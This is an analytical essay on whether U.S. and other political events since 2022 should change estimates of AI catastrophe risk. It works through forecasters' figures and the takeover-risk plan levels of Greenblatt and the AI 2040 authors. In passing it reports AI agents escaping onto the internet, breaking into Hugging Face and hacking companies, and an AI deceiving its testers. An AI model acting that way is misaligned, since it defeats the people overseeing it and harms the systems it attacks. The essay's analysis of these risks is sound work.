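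*Have we already lost?* gives reasons for hope in its third part. Almost nobody in AI or government wants to die, and the author suspects that no major actor would knowingly release a misaligned superintelligence out of malice. American voters in both parties are wary of AI, though mostly because of jobs and electricity. Government safety institutes and company safety teams had survived, and many had grown. Two of the reasons were new since 2024. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, which made it more plausible that a relatively careful company could hold a lead, and improvised alignment methods had kept working on stronger models than some people had expected.

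The author also thought that fast AI progress and American hostility toward Europe had some benefits. Fast progress had made the risks concrete, and people tend to be more reasonable about concrete dangers. Anthropic, for example, was then withholding its Mythos model from the public because of what it could do to insecure software. European countries had sent troops to Greenland to defend it against the United States, which would have been unthinkable in 2024, and the author thought they might now act drastically against a reckless American AI project if their leaders became convinced of the danger. A commenter pointed out that the European countries had sent only about 200 troops. Another asked what Europe could do to slow an American company, but noted as a partial answer that Taiwan's chip factories depend on Dutch machines.

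The author therefore sees the quarrel with the allies as both harmful and helpful, because it makes a joint agreement less likely and unilateral resistance more likely. They do not say which effect is larger, and they give no p(doom) in any of the three parts. Their "no" does not imply that they think catastrophe is unlikely. By their definition, someone could think catastrophe likely and still deny that the community had lost, as long as people could still do something about it.

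### When companies weaken their promises

The series gives more weight to company commitments than to the administration, which seems right because the 2024 plan relied on companies to create the pause. In the scenario from the original blog post, a company would halt development when tests revealed a real danger and continue when the fear proved overblown. Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote looser policies than Anthropic's. Many other companies never mentioned withdrawing a model, and by early 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had plausibly violated its own policy.

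Anthropic then made its policy substantially less strict. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). This probably mattered more than similar changes at any other company, because Anthropic pioneered these policies and employed so many of the people who believed in them.

It is hard to tell how much such a retreat should change an estimate of the risk. Dropping the promise made the world more dangerous if Anthropic would otherwise have kept it. But if competition would have forced the company to continue anyway, the announcement only revealed a risk that already existed. The series leans toward the second reading, since it concludes that the original vision of these policies in general "seems unlikely to work".

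Revoking Biden's order also made companies' voluntary commitments less reliable, although it had no formal connection to them. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* lists four conditions for relying on such commitments: there are few companies involved, they are willing to cooperate, outsiders can see what they are doing, and someone is ready to step in if they break their word. The author thought that only the first was roughly met by February 2025. Without Biden's order or SB 1047, there was not even basic transparency.

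The same author read the companies' new safety frameworks with this in mind. Microsoft's was better than the author had expected. In it, the company said it would stop development if things were bad enough, but the author saw no practical barrier to executives bypassing the framework. xAI admitted in its draft that its plans for loss of control were unfinished. Someone who already gave such documents little weight in 2025 would have had to revise their estimate of the risk less when Anthropic changed its policy a year later.

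### Upward revisions with a number

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, is the clearest case of someone who raised his estimate and mentioned politics. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, published in July 2025, he put the chance of human extinction from AI at "maybe 3%". In May he had told the podcast *Doom Debates* that the chance was low because people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. He says he used to think extinction "vanishingly unlikely" but gives no earlier number, so the size of the rise is unknown. His estimate would have risen thirtyfold if it started at 0.1%, or threefold if it started at 1%.

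Marcus's main reason was Musk. While presenting xAI's new model, Grok 4, Musk had said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Grok was producing antisemitic abuse that the company could not stop, and xAI had apparently skipped or botched safety checks that were standard at other developers. Marcus imagined a reckless and very powerful person putting poorly controlled AI into military systems and billions of robots.

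In his account, the lack of regulation makes the risk worse, but it did not prompt him to revise his estimate. He wrote that the risk was real "especially in the current anti-regulatory regime", and he called for liability, audits and international treaties because voluntary agreements would not be enough. He did not mention the revoked order, the Paris summit, or the Senate's vote weeks earlier to protect state AI laws, which was good news by his standards. He seems to have been reacting to a company and its owner, and to have seen federal policy as the reason nobody would restrain them.

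The other numerical rise is larger and owes even less to politics. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* updates a figure of 3.38% that the same writer published about a year before. Both figures start from the product of the writer's own probabilities for a chain of claims, which was 37.5% in 2025 and 42.2% in 2026. The old method then shrank this result more than tenfold to allow for various doubts. The new method averages it with the much lower estimate of a panel of skilled forecasters, which gets 60% of the weight. Applying the new method to the old 37.5% gives about 15.5%, so roughly 12 of the 14 points come from the change in method and only about two from anything learned during the year.

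Politics still plays some part in the method. One of the old reasons for lowering the estimate was that AI developers and government officials, who had the best information, did not seem alarmed. The writer now calls that "incredibly politically naive", because officials might have missed the danger, or seen it and been too afraid for their careers to speak. The writer had lost faith in officials' judgement generally, and does not attribute this to the 2025 change in policy. The writer even counts the administration's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models as a good sign, but thinks the administration handled them badly.

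Most of the pessimism about American policy came without a number. Nobody seems to have published a revision like Jay Bailey's from 2023 but in the opposite direction, with figures for before and after and the election or the revoked order as the main reason. One likely explanation is that the writers were trying to decide what to work on, and for that they only needed to know that a federal safety law had become less likely, not whether the probability of catastrophe had gone from 20% to 23%. The claim that the 2025 change raised people's p(doom) is therefore mostly an inference from what they wrote about politics.

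### How much was lost

American states and foreign governments continued to make rules while the federal government pulled back. California and New York passed AI laws, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. These rules apply to the leading American developers, which do business in all those places. But the rules are only partly reassuring, because Trump's order of December 2025 put the state laws at risk in court, and none of the rules would stop a company from building a system that it considered safe enough.

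Another reply is that the 2023 measures were already weak. In *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, a participant described feeling intense fear while watching the Bletchley summit, because so much effort was going into a consensus that nobody was supposed to disturb. They did not think people who took a danger seriously would behave this way. Companies had moved from saying when they would pause to saying what would justify going further. Someone who thought in 2023 that the measures were weak had no reason to lower their estimate of the risk then, and little reason to raise it when the measures disappeared.

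How much the election raised the risk also depends on what the alternative would have been. Before the 2024 election, a forum commenter argued that the Biden administration had done useful work on AI safety largely despite Kamala Harris. At the time of the Bletchley summit, she had urged governments to look beyond existential risk to existing harms such as bias. A Harris administration would probably have kept the Biden order. But a forecaster who compares Trump's policy with that of an imagined president devoted to preventing extinction will overstate the election's effect on the risk.

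The administration then became much less predictable. By May 2026 the White House was considering formal oversight of new models, and The Week's *AI* quotes a journalist at The Verge who thought it had "pulled a 180". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that critics of the plans feared a licensing scheme that officials could use to block models they considered "woke" or to extract favours from companies. X-Risk Daily's *Trump abruptly cancels AI safety executive order* (2026) reports that Trump cancelled an order on AI safety on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks intervened. The next month his government forced two of Anthropic's models offline. Anyone who had revised their estimate sharply after each of these events would have had to reverse the change within weeks.

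### The case that faster American progress is safer

Supporters of the 2025 policy think the danger lies in holding back. "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vance said in Paris. He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He warned that if America chose the wrong approach to technologies that people might consider dangerous, it would put at risk both its economy and the future of the political project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. He also distrusted companies that asked for safety rules. When a dominant firm asks for regulation, he said, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the firm. He worried that a few very large companies would use AI to censor people and control their thoughts.

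*Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025) made a similar argument four days after Trump revoked Biden's order. The piece, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said the order imposed the same rules on everyone from the top down and threatened to stifle innovation and let established companies capture their regulator. The Spectator Australia conceded that the order looked benign, but called its revocation a policy switch that "might save us all".

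These supporters rarely speak of p(doom), but their view implies that rules slowing American newcomers raise it, because they expect the worst outcomes to come from a hostile government or a few protected companies controlling the most powerful AI. The revocation would therefore lower a supporter's estimate, though it would raise a critic's.

*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* attacks the safety movement's strategy with a related argument that doesn't depend on admiring Trump. It denies that slower development would lead to more care or wiser decisions, and says nobody has explained how it would except Yudkowsky, who would wait for breakthroughs that make people more intelligent. This is too strong, because a delay would at least give testers and alignment researchers more time with each generation of models. But it is fair to ask for an explanation, and people who raised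 their estimates because America sped up should be able to say what they expected anyone to do with the extra time.

Critics also dispute the supporters' facts. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* rejects Vance's claim that large technology companies wanted regulation, since OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all opposed the relevant rules. It also objects that the government threatened tariffs on its allies and on the processors that AI runs on, when doing whatever it took to beat China would have been understandable.

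The chip trade is the hardest part of the record to reconcile with the supporters' case. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*, the administration loosened its export rules in late 2025 so that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has roughly six times the processing power of the deliberately weakened chip it had been selling there. Someone who thinks an American lead keeps the world safe should count that sale as bad news, even if they welcomed the end of Biden's order.

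## The view that political news should hardly move the estimate

Some people who followed the same political events closely barely changed their estimates. Toby Ord thought the good and bad developments had offset each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect disaster unless governments stop the development of superintelligence, so lesser measures make little difference to their estimates. Several critics of p(doom) think the figures are too rough to reflect the effect of a summit or an election.

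### When good and bad news cancel out

Ord's figure of 1 in 10 for AI comes from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In his February 2024 talk, he weighed three developments since then.

He thought language models had mixed effects. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned by trial and error how to beat an opponent. They contained no information about human values, and nobody knew how to add it. Language models do not pursue goals by default, and they are trained on a vast amount of human writing about how people treat each other, so the remaining problem is to make them care about human values. But language models need so much computing power that the once cautious AI laboratories came to depend on large companies, which wanted products quickly and more control over the research.

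Racing between companies had made things worse. In 2023 Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to compete with Google's search business, and Google merged its two AI laboratories and had the combined laboratory put its models directly into products. Ord feared that Microsoft and Google, which understood the dangers less well than the laboratories did, would resist helpful regulation and make it harder to stop development if a system looked too dangerous.

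Ord called the overall picture for AI "mixed", with better governance as the good news. He told the audience that he had rounded his figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed by that much.

Rob Wiblin asked Ord about his 1 in 10 estimate again in 2025, in an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Ord said he was not sure whether it had gone up or down. He now put more emphasis on luck. AI had turned out to imitate human reasoning and not to be an agent by default, and he called these "real gifts". Developers had built this kind of AI because it was the easiest kind to build, not because it was safer. Ord thought such accidents had affected safety more than any deliberate attempt to steer the technology, though he remained very concerned that companies would cut corners to win.

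The interview contains another example of possible luck that no government had arranged. Because training ever bigger models seemed to be bringing smaller improvements, companies had begun letting models compute for longer on each task. If future gains came from this extra computing, Ord said, a system that might have cost a dollar an hour to run could cost $10,000 an hour when it first appeared. Wiblin found this reassuring, because a rogue AI could not get enough computing power to run many copies of itself, and researchers would have a few years to study such systems before they became cheap. Ord agreed, but added that the high price would not last.

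If Ord is right about luck, a forecaster who reads every bill and ignores the engineering will miss most of what matters. But it doesn't follow that political news should have little effect. Two large effects can cancel. A 1 in 10 risk means odds of 1 to 9. Imagine that racing multiplied those odds by one and a half and that better governance cut them by a third. The odds would be back at 1 to 9, but without the governance they would have been 1 to 6, or about 14%. In this example governments were worth four percentage points, although the estimate never moved. (Ord would still have rounded 14% to 1 in 10, so his unchanged figure reveals little about how large either effect was.)

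There is also little reason to expect the balance to last. The race that Ord described in 2024 grew out of competition over search and coincided with the surge of government attention. The effects might keep offsetting each other if government attention itself caused racing, but Ord did not argue that. In 2025 American policy turned toward acceleration while the companies kept racing, so two of his three developments then pointed toward more danger. The third has become less reassuring. AI agents spread widely in 2025, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, and by the following summer some of them were hacking other companies. Anyone repeating Ord's 2024 exercise today would find it harder to conclude that the effects cancel.

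Political and institutional changes do affect Ord's view of other risks. In the same talk, he judged that nuclear risk had gone up because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was nearing its end, and funding for work on arms reduction had collapsed. He reached no such judgment about AI because the developments there pointed in different directions.

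### If only a halt would make much difference

Yudkowsky and Soares think that current methods would almost certainly produce a superintelligence that kills everyone, however carefully a company followed the rules now on offer. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which both men co-wrote for MIRI, explains why. It argues that AI will not stop improving at the human level, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and that these are very likely to be the wrong goals because developers don't know how to give it the ones they intend. It also argues that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. It concludes that extinction is the "expected outcome", but that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert it.

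Most governance events since 2022 fall well short of that. A law that requires a company to publish a safety plan leaves the company free to build the system. A pre-release test might reveal that a model has dangerous goals, but on this view nobody would know how to give it better ones, and someone would still have to forbid the next attempt. In 2023 Yudkowsky objected to the proposed six-month pause on similar grounds. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

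Modest regulation can therefore do little to lower a very high conditional estimate. A pessimist might put the chance of catastrophe at 95% if companies build superintelligence with no new rules, and at 93% if they build it under rules like California's. Even certainty that such rules will pass would lower her overall estimate by at most two points. For someone whose two figures are 30% and 20%, it could lower the estimate by up to ten. But if the pessimist thinks a halt would reduce the risk to 20%, her estimate could differ by 75 points depending on whether a halt happens, so she should follow that question more closely than almost anyone.

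Yudkowsky's low expectations of people make ordinary political setbacks matter even less. In an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" and wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the post. Someone who already believed this in 2022 had little reason to change their estimate when a president revoked a reporting requirement.

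Yudkowsky and Soares mostly welcome a change in who takes the danger seriously. In their anniversary post of September 2026, Yudkowsky and colleagues note that their book won praise from people as far apart as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress that January. The rest of their review of the year is largely about what AI systems did, including Mythos's ability to hack at the level of a nation state and the OpenAI agents that got loose on the internet. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares also took some hope from the Hugging Face break-in. Although the break-in was a technical accident, his reason was political, in that the public had seen part of what he warns about, apparently without lasting harm.

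Soares gave his own odds in an October 2026 podcast that Gioino quotes. Asked whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade." He added that he did not think this was inevitable. His answer fits any probability from 51% to near certainty, so it doesn't show whether political news has changed his mind. He could have become much more hopeful about a treaty and still given the same answer.

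Soares's conditional forecast has been stable. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) wrote in September that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything remotely like current techniques, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die". He and his MIRI colleagues had written nearly the same thing thirteen months earlier. The summits, state laws and White House reversals in between gave him no reason to change the forecast, because it assumes that someone builds the system.

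The measures he has in mind are far more drastic than anything governments have tried. According to Gioino, he thinks countries should treat a rogue superintelligence as at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons. He can imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if people there were trying to build one and had a real chance of succeeding. With an unlimited budget, he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips.

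The most direct reply is that 95% is too high. Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare, argued that the case for doom depends on three unsettled questions. Anyone who thinks the answers might be reassuring should have a lower conditional estimate. Ordinary regulation would then matter again, because careful companies could avoid some dangers that careless ones might not.

People who accept the high estimate can still have good reason to follow politics. *Today might be my last birthday* also calls for governments to stop the race. Its writer once largely ignored governments, thinking they could not be sane enough to intervene, but has since changed their mind. The scientists' statement on extinction, the endorsements for Yudkowsky and Soares's book and Hinton's Nobel Prize have made it easier to get officials to listen. The writer also thinks a halt is practicable, since a few firms control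 much of the AI supply chain and the United States could stop the race alone or with China. The statement, endorsements and prize did not restrict any company, but each may have made a halt slightly more likely.

If a halt would lower a pessimist's estimate of catastrophe by 75 points, an event that raises the chance of a halt by one point lowers the overall estimate by three quarters of a point. Sherman holding up a book probably lowers it by less than that. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably be pleased by such news without changing their estimates.

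Others would accept less than a permanent halt if it came soon. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, wrote in November that without a slowdown superintelligence might well arrive by early 2028. If the leading company fails to solve alignment during the final burst of progress, he thinks there is a substantial chance that only an aggressive slowdown or a pause within six to twelve months would avoid catastrophe. He recommends pressing the companies directly and lobbying California, and would lobby Washington for a pause only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. On his view, an order from the governor of California next spring could change the estimate a great deal, but even a very strict federal law would hardly matter if it took effect in 2029.

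Critics who put the risk near zero also ignore policy news, but they do so because they don't believe in the hazard that the policy addresses. The tech critic Paris Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products, according to Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026). The psychologist Steven Pinker separates AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) acknowledges that Pinker has argued AI might not be so dangerous.

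### Whether such rough numbers can register a summit

Ord's rounding would hide nearly every revision that anyone has attributed to politics. On a scale that goes from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 to 1, every estimate between about 3% and 32% becomes 1 in 10, including both Jay Bailey's 30% and his 25%. The scale works badly for high estimates, since Daniel Kokotajlo's 85% and 70% both become certainty. Someone at 10% would have to decide that the risk had more than tripled, or fallen by more than two thirds, before the published figure changed, and a summit is unlikely to cause a revision that large.

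Ord chose a coarse scale to compare AI with dangers such as climate change, which he put at 1 in 1,000. The scale suits that purpose but is much too coarse for tracking one person's opinion from year to year. Bailey seems to have been thinking in steps of five points, so his revision, which meant he was somewhat less worried than before, was probably the smallest he could express.

The change in Bailey's estimate can still be informative, even if his 30% was badly wrong. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy will still show that someone has lost weight. Any error in his first figure probably affected the second too, so the difference between them may be more trustworthy than either figure. This holds only if he used the same method both times. The forum writer's p(doom), for example, rose to 17.42% mainly because the method changed.

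A more basic objection is that probability is unsuited to the question. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky distinguishes risk, where people know the distribution of outcomes, from uncertainty, where they have no past cases from which to estimate it. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, thinks that percentages for existential threats create "an illusion of precision". He accepts their use if everyone understands that they express subjective confidence. By that standard, Bailey's revision is legitimate, since he reported a change in his confidence and gave the reason.

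*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) goes further and proposes alternatives. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die. One side has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable probability of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief in a star, the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank, so its Plausibility, whatever the contrary evidence leaves open, is 4/6. The gap between the two is ignorance, which Lohn thinks dominates the question of AI catastrophe.

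He would have experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance. The probability depends on the first two:

probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of concerned people put it at 25%. Both groups could have the same C, the case for catastrophe, of 0.05%. The sceptics would get their answer if N, the case against, was 49.95%, and the concerned group would get theirs if N was only 0.15% and nearly everything else was ignorance. The groups would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and about how much anyone knows.

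In these terms, Bailey's revision could reflect very little new information. Suppose, for illustration, that he starts with a C of 3%, an N of 7% and 90% ignorance, which makes his probability 3/10, or 30%. Then governments start to take AI seriously, and he moves two points from ignorance to N. His Plausibility only slips from 93% to 91%, but his probability falls to 3/12, or 25%, because it is a ratio of two small numbers. If he had instead split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the same news would have taken him from 48% to 47%. This is probably the best case for distrusting small revisions, since a reader who doesn't know how someone handles their ignorance can't tell whether a five-point change reflects a large discovery or a tiny one.

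Lohn's method has problems of its own, most of which he admits. Experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", and they have had more practice with probabilities than with his method. The rules for combining several experts' views can also produce very different results. In one of his examples, two experts have 15% and 20% confidence in catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives about 4%.

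His practical advice, which is easier to follow, is that policymakers should keep asking for the probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Those questions suit political news well because their answers can record changes that a single percentage can't. For example, the founding of a safety institute adds a little to the evidence against catastrophe but doesn't weaken the evidence for it, such as an AI system that has deceived its testers.

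But knowing little is a poor reason to ignore news, because the less someone knows, the more a single piece of relevant evidence should change their estimate. Someone who tosses an unfamiliar coin three times and sees three heads might put the chance of another head at 80%, using a standard rule that adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the count. If the fourth toss is a tail, the same rule gives 67%. If the 80% had come from about three hundred tosses, one tail would have lowered it by less than a third of a percentage point. A summit declaration bears only loosely on whether AI will kill people, which is a better reason for a small revision than the roughness of the estimate.

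In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) focuses more on the purpose of the figures than on what they measure. He points out that people make predictions as small talk, to get attention and to build a reputation, and only sometimes to help anyone make a decision. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He retells a story about a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never thought seriously about whether customers would want it in mainframes, laptops or games consoles. Similarly, a p(doom) that falls by five points after a summit doesn't show whether the forecaster now expects better testing, a treaty or a slower race.

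Harford prefers forecasts that can be checked against events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest disaster at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The estimates for smaller disasters are more useful for judging political news. If the forecasters lowered them after a new law, people could eventually count the disasters and see whether the change was justified.

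## How much of the risk depends on what governments do

People who lowered, raised or kept their estimates mostly agree about what governments did between 2022 and 2026, but they disagree about how much a stronger effort would reduce the risk and how likely governments are to make one.

A forecaster who imagines only an effective brake or an unchecked race has two conditional estimates to weigh. Governments have many options in between, so a fuller version of the calculation divides the future into levels of political will:

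overall estimate = p₁ × r₁ + p₂ × r₂ + … + pₙ × rₙ

Each p is the chance that political will ends up at that level, and each r is the probability of catastrophe if it does. The p's add up to 100%, so news that makes one level more likely has to make another less likely. As with two futures, if the r's stay the same, the size of the revision is the number of percentage points that move from one level to another, multiplied by the difference in risk between those levels.

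### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, published *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. It describes five descending levels of political will, each with less time for safety work than the one before.

- Plan A: countries cooperate closely enough to gain about ten years for safety work, and AI becomes more capable slowly and under control.
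- Plan B: the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety.
- Plan C: the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems, perhaps in a makeshift way.
- Plan D: the company as a whole shows little interest. A small team inside it has limited computing power, which it uses to get safety research out of AI systems and to prepare a handover that might be safe.
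- Plan E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. (People might survive a takeover, so these figures are not quite a p(doom).)

If an election moves 10 percentage points of probability from Plan A to Plan E, the overall estimate rises by 0.10 × (75 − 7) = 6.8 points. A fall from 30% to 25%, like Jay Bailey's in 2023, would require moving about 7 points from Plan E to Plan A. But hardly any event could take someone from expecting almost no effort to expecting a decade of international cooperation. A summit or a new testing institute is more likely to shift their expectations by one level, and neighbouring levels differ less in risk.

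Governments also account for only part of this range. International cooperation or the US government provides the time in Plans A and B, but Plans C, D and E differ mostly in what happens inside AI companies. Some of the 68 points between best and worst therefore depend on company heads and their staff. Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better.

### The July 2026 scenario

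Greenblatt later helped write *AI 2040*, a much longer treatment of the same idea. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo has led since leaving OpenAI. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

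The deal doesn't require the two governments to trust each other. They would track down nearly all the world's AI chips and send inspectors to each other's data centres, and companies would have to publish almost everything about how they train new models. AI would keep improving up to about the level of the best human experts, then pause there until researchers had solved alignment.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of this plan, compared it with the alternatives. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's estimates, which assume that the US attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the plan's co-authors, including Greenblatt and Kokotajlo.

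| Plan | What happens | Lifland's risk of AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China make a verified deal to slow down | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows American companies by at least two months | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company slows down by at least a month, without regulation | 60% | 10–20% |
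| D | Companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland is not at all confident in the exact numbers, but he says he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. His figures still suggest that moving probability between neighbouring levels changes the overall estimate only a little. Moving 10 points from D to C lowers it by 1.5 points, and moving 10 from C to C+ lowers it by half a point. A five-point fall like Bailey's would require moving 33 points from D to C, or all 100 from C to C+, which means going from certainty that there would be no such regulation to certainty that there would be. The largest change comes from moving probability from B to A, where 10 points lower the estimate by 2.2.

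Most of the laws and orders that people cite would not count as a change of level. C+ requires regulation that delays the companies by at least two months, and there is little sign that Biden's order or California's SB 53 did that. In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that such a law matters but would not stop the companies from racing.

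A modest law might still make a stronger one more likely. Kokotajlo regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the United States and China make their deal. He now thinks that America should regulate its own companies first, because China would take an offer more seriously from a government that had already accepted some of the burdens. On that view, a domestic law that slowed the companies would lower the estimate both directly and by raising the chance of Plan A. The second effect could easily be larger, since on Lifland's figures, moving two percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the estimate almost as much as moving 20 from Plan C to Plan C+.

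### What the odds of Plan A are worth

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI system by mistake, especially in the early years when they have little experience. The next most likely is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI.

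To see how much the range of 5–20% matters, assume for illustration that the chance of catastrophe is 70% if nothing like Plan A happens. At the bottom of the range:

0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 70% = about 67%

At the top:

0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 70% = 59%

Someone who switched from the most pessimistic of these views about a deal to the most optimistic would therefore quadruple their estimate of its chances, but their p(doom) would fall by only about eight points. They would still think catastrophe was more likely than not.

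Governments could still matter a lot. In the same example, a deal that was certain to happen would cut the risk from 70% to 15%. The estimate moves so little because the authors think governments probably won't take this step, the one that would help most.

### Kokotajlo's change of view in August 2026

Kokotajlo had already changed his odds within a month of publishing the scenario. In the interview with Lawfare, recorded on 3 August, the host Kevin Frazier said that after the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, Kokotajlo had raised the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut the chance of Plan D, the default race, from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures or explain them. (The older pair matches the ranges that Hamamoto gives, so those were probably the authors' odds before the change.)

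Earlier in the interview, Kokotajlo had called another event, the July petition for a coordinated slowdown, "really encouraging". More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed it before OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. Until recently, he said, Plan D was basically what the companies said they were going to do, but he summed up their new position as "How about not plan D?" He never said that the petition had changed his numbers, but it would explain why Plan D lost so much more than Plan A gained, because the companies had distanced themselves from an all-out race without committing to any particular alternative.

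The endorsement is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a company that asks the government to slow everyone down hasn't yet accepted any cost or delay itself. *AI #179 Part 2* quotes a reporter's notes from a visit to Congress by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called the petition "very important". According to the notes, OpenAI had also taken part in the "language". If that means it helped word the petition, its later support was no surprise. Still, a company that publicly endorses a slowdown will find it harder to lobby against one, so it was reasonable to revise estimates somewhat.

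Frazier didn't ask for a new p(doom), but the size of the political effect can be estimated. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover at 90% under Plan D and about 70% under Plan C. Of the 10 points that left Plan D, three went to Plan A. Suppose that the other seven went to something like Plan C, and treat takeover and catastrophe as the same thing:

0.03 × (90 − 15) + 0.07 × (90 − 70) = 2.25 + 1.4 = about 3.7 points

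The three percentage points that moved to Plan A contribute more to the fall than the seven that moved to Plan C. This fall reflects only the political part of the change. The break-in might also have persuaded Kokotajlo that AI systems were harder to control than he had thought. If that had raised the risk at every level by four percentage points, his overall estimate would have gone up slightly.

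### Disagreement about the risk at each level

The risk levels are judgements, and the scenario's authors disagree about them far more than about politics. Before August, Kokotajlo gave Plan D a 30% chance of happening and Greenblatt gave it 28%. But Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover under Plan D at 90%, while Greenblatt puts it at 45%, so Plan D adds 27 percentage points to Kokotajlo's overall estimate and about 13 to Greenblatt's. For Plan C, the authors' estimates of the risk range from about 20% (Greenblatt) to about 70% (Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the lead author).

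The definitions also vary between sources. Greenblatt gave 7% for Plan A in 2025, while in the 2026 estimates the individual authors, apparently including him, put the risk of takeover under Plan A at between 19% and 30%. He may have become more pessimistic, but the newer figures also allow for governments carrying out the plan badly. Kokotajlo's 15% is below the 2026 range, presumably because he was counting only total catastrophe. Comparing one number from each source could therefore make a difference in definitions look like a change in the estimated risk.

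People also worry about outcomes other than takeover. Lifland thinks Plan A has a 72% chance of avoiding takeover but only a 42% chance of leading to a great future. The 30-point gap includes futures in which a few people use obedient AI to seize power permanently. Some people count such futures in their p(doom), so their estimates for every level would be higher than those in the table.

The order of the levels also depends on what governments do. Plan B asks much more of the government than C+ does, but Lifland's estimate of takeover risk is only five percentage points lower under Plan B, and he gives both plans a 25% chance of a great future. Plan B could also start a war with China. The authors worry that politicians would adopt the sabotage without the slowdown, and think this would combine the drawbacks of a race with an early escalation. A forecaster who shares that worry should raise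 her estimate of the risk when the US government takes a sudden interest in AI as a weapon, even though political will has in some sense increased.

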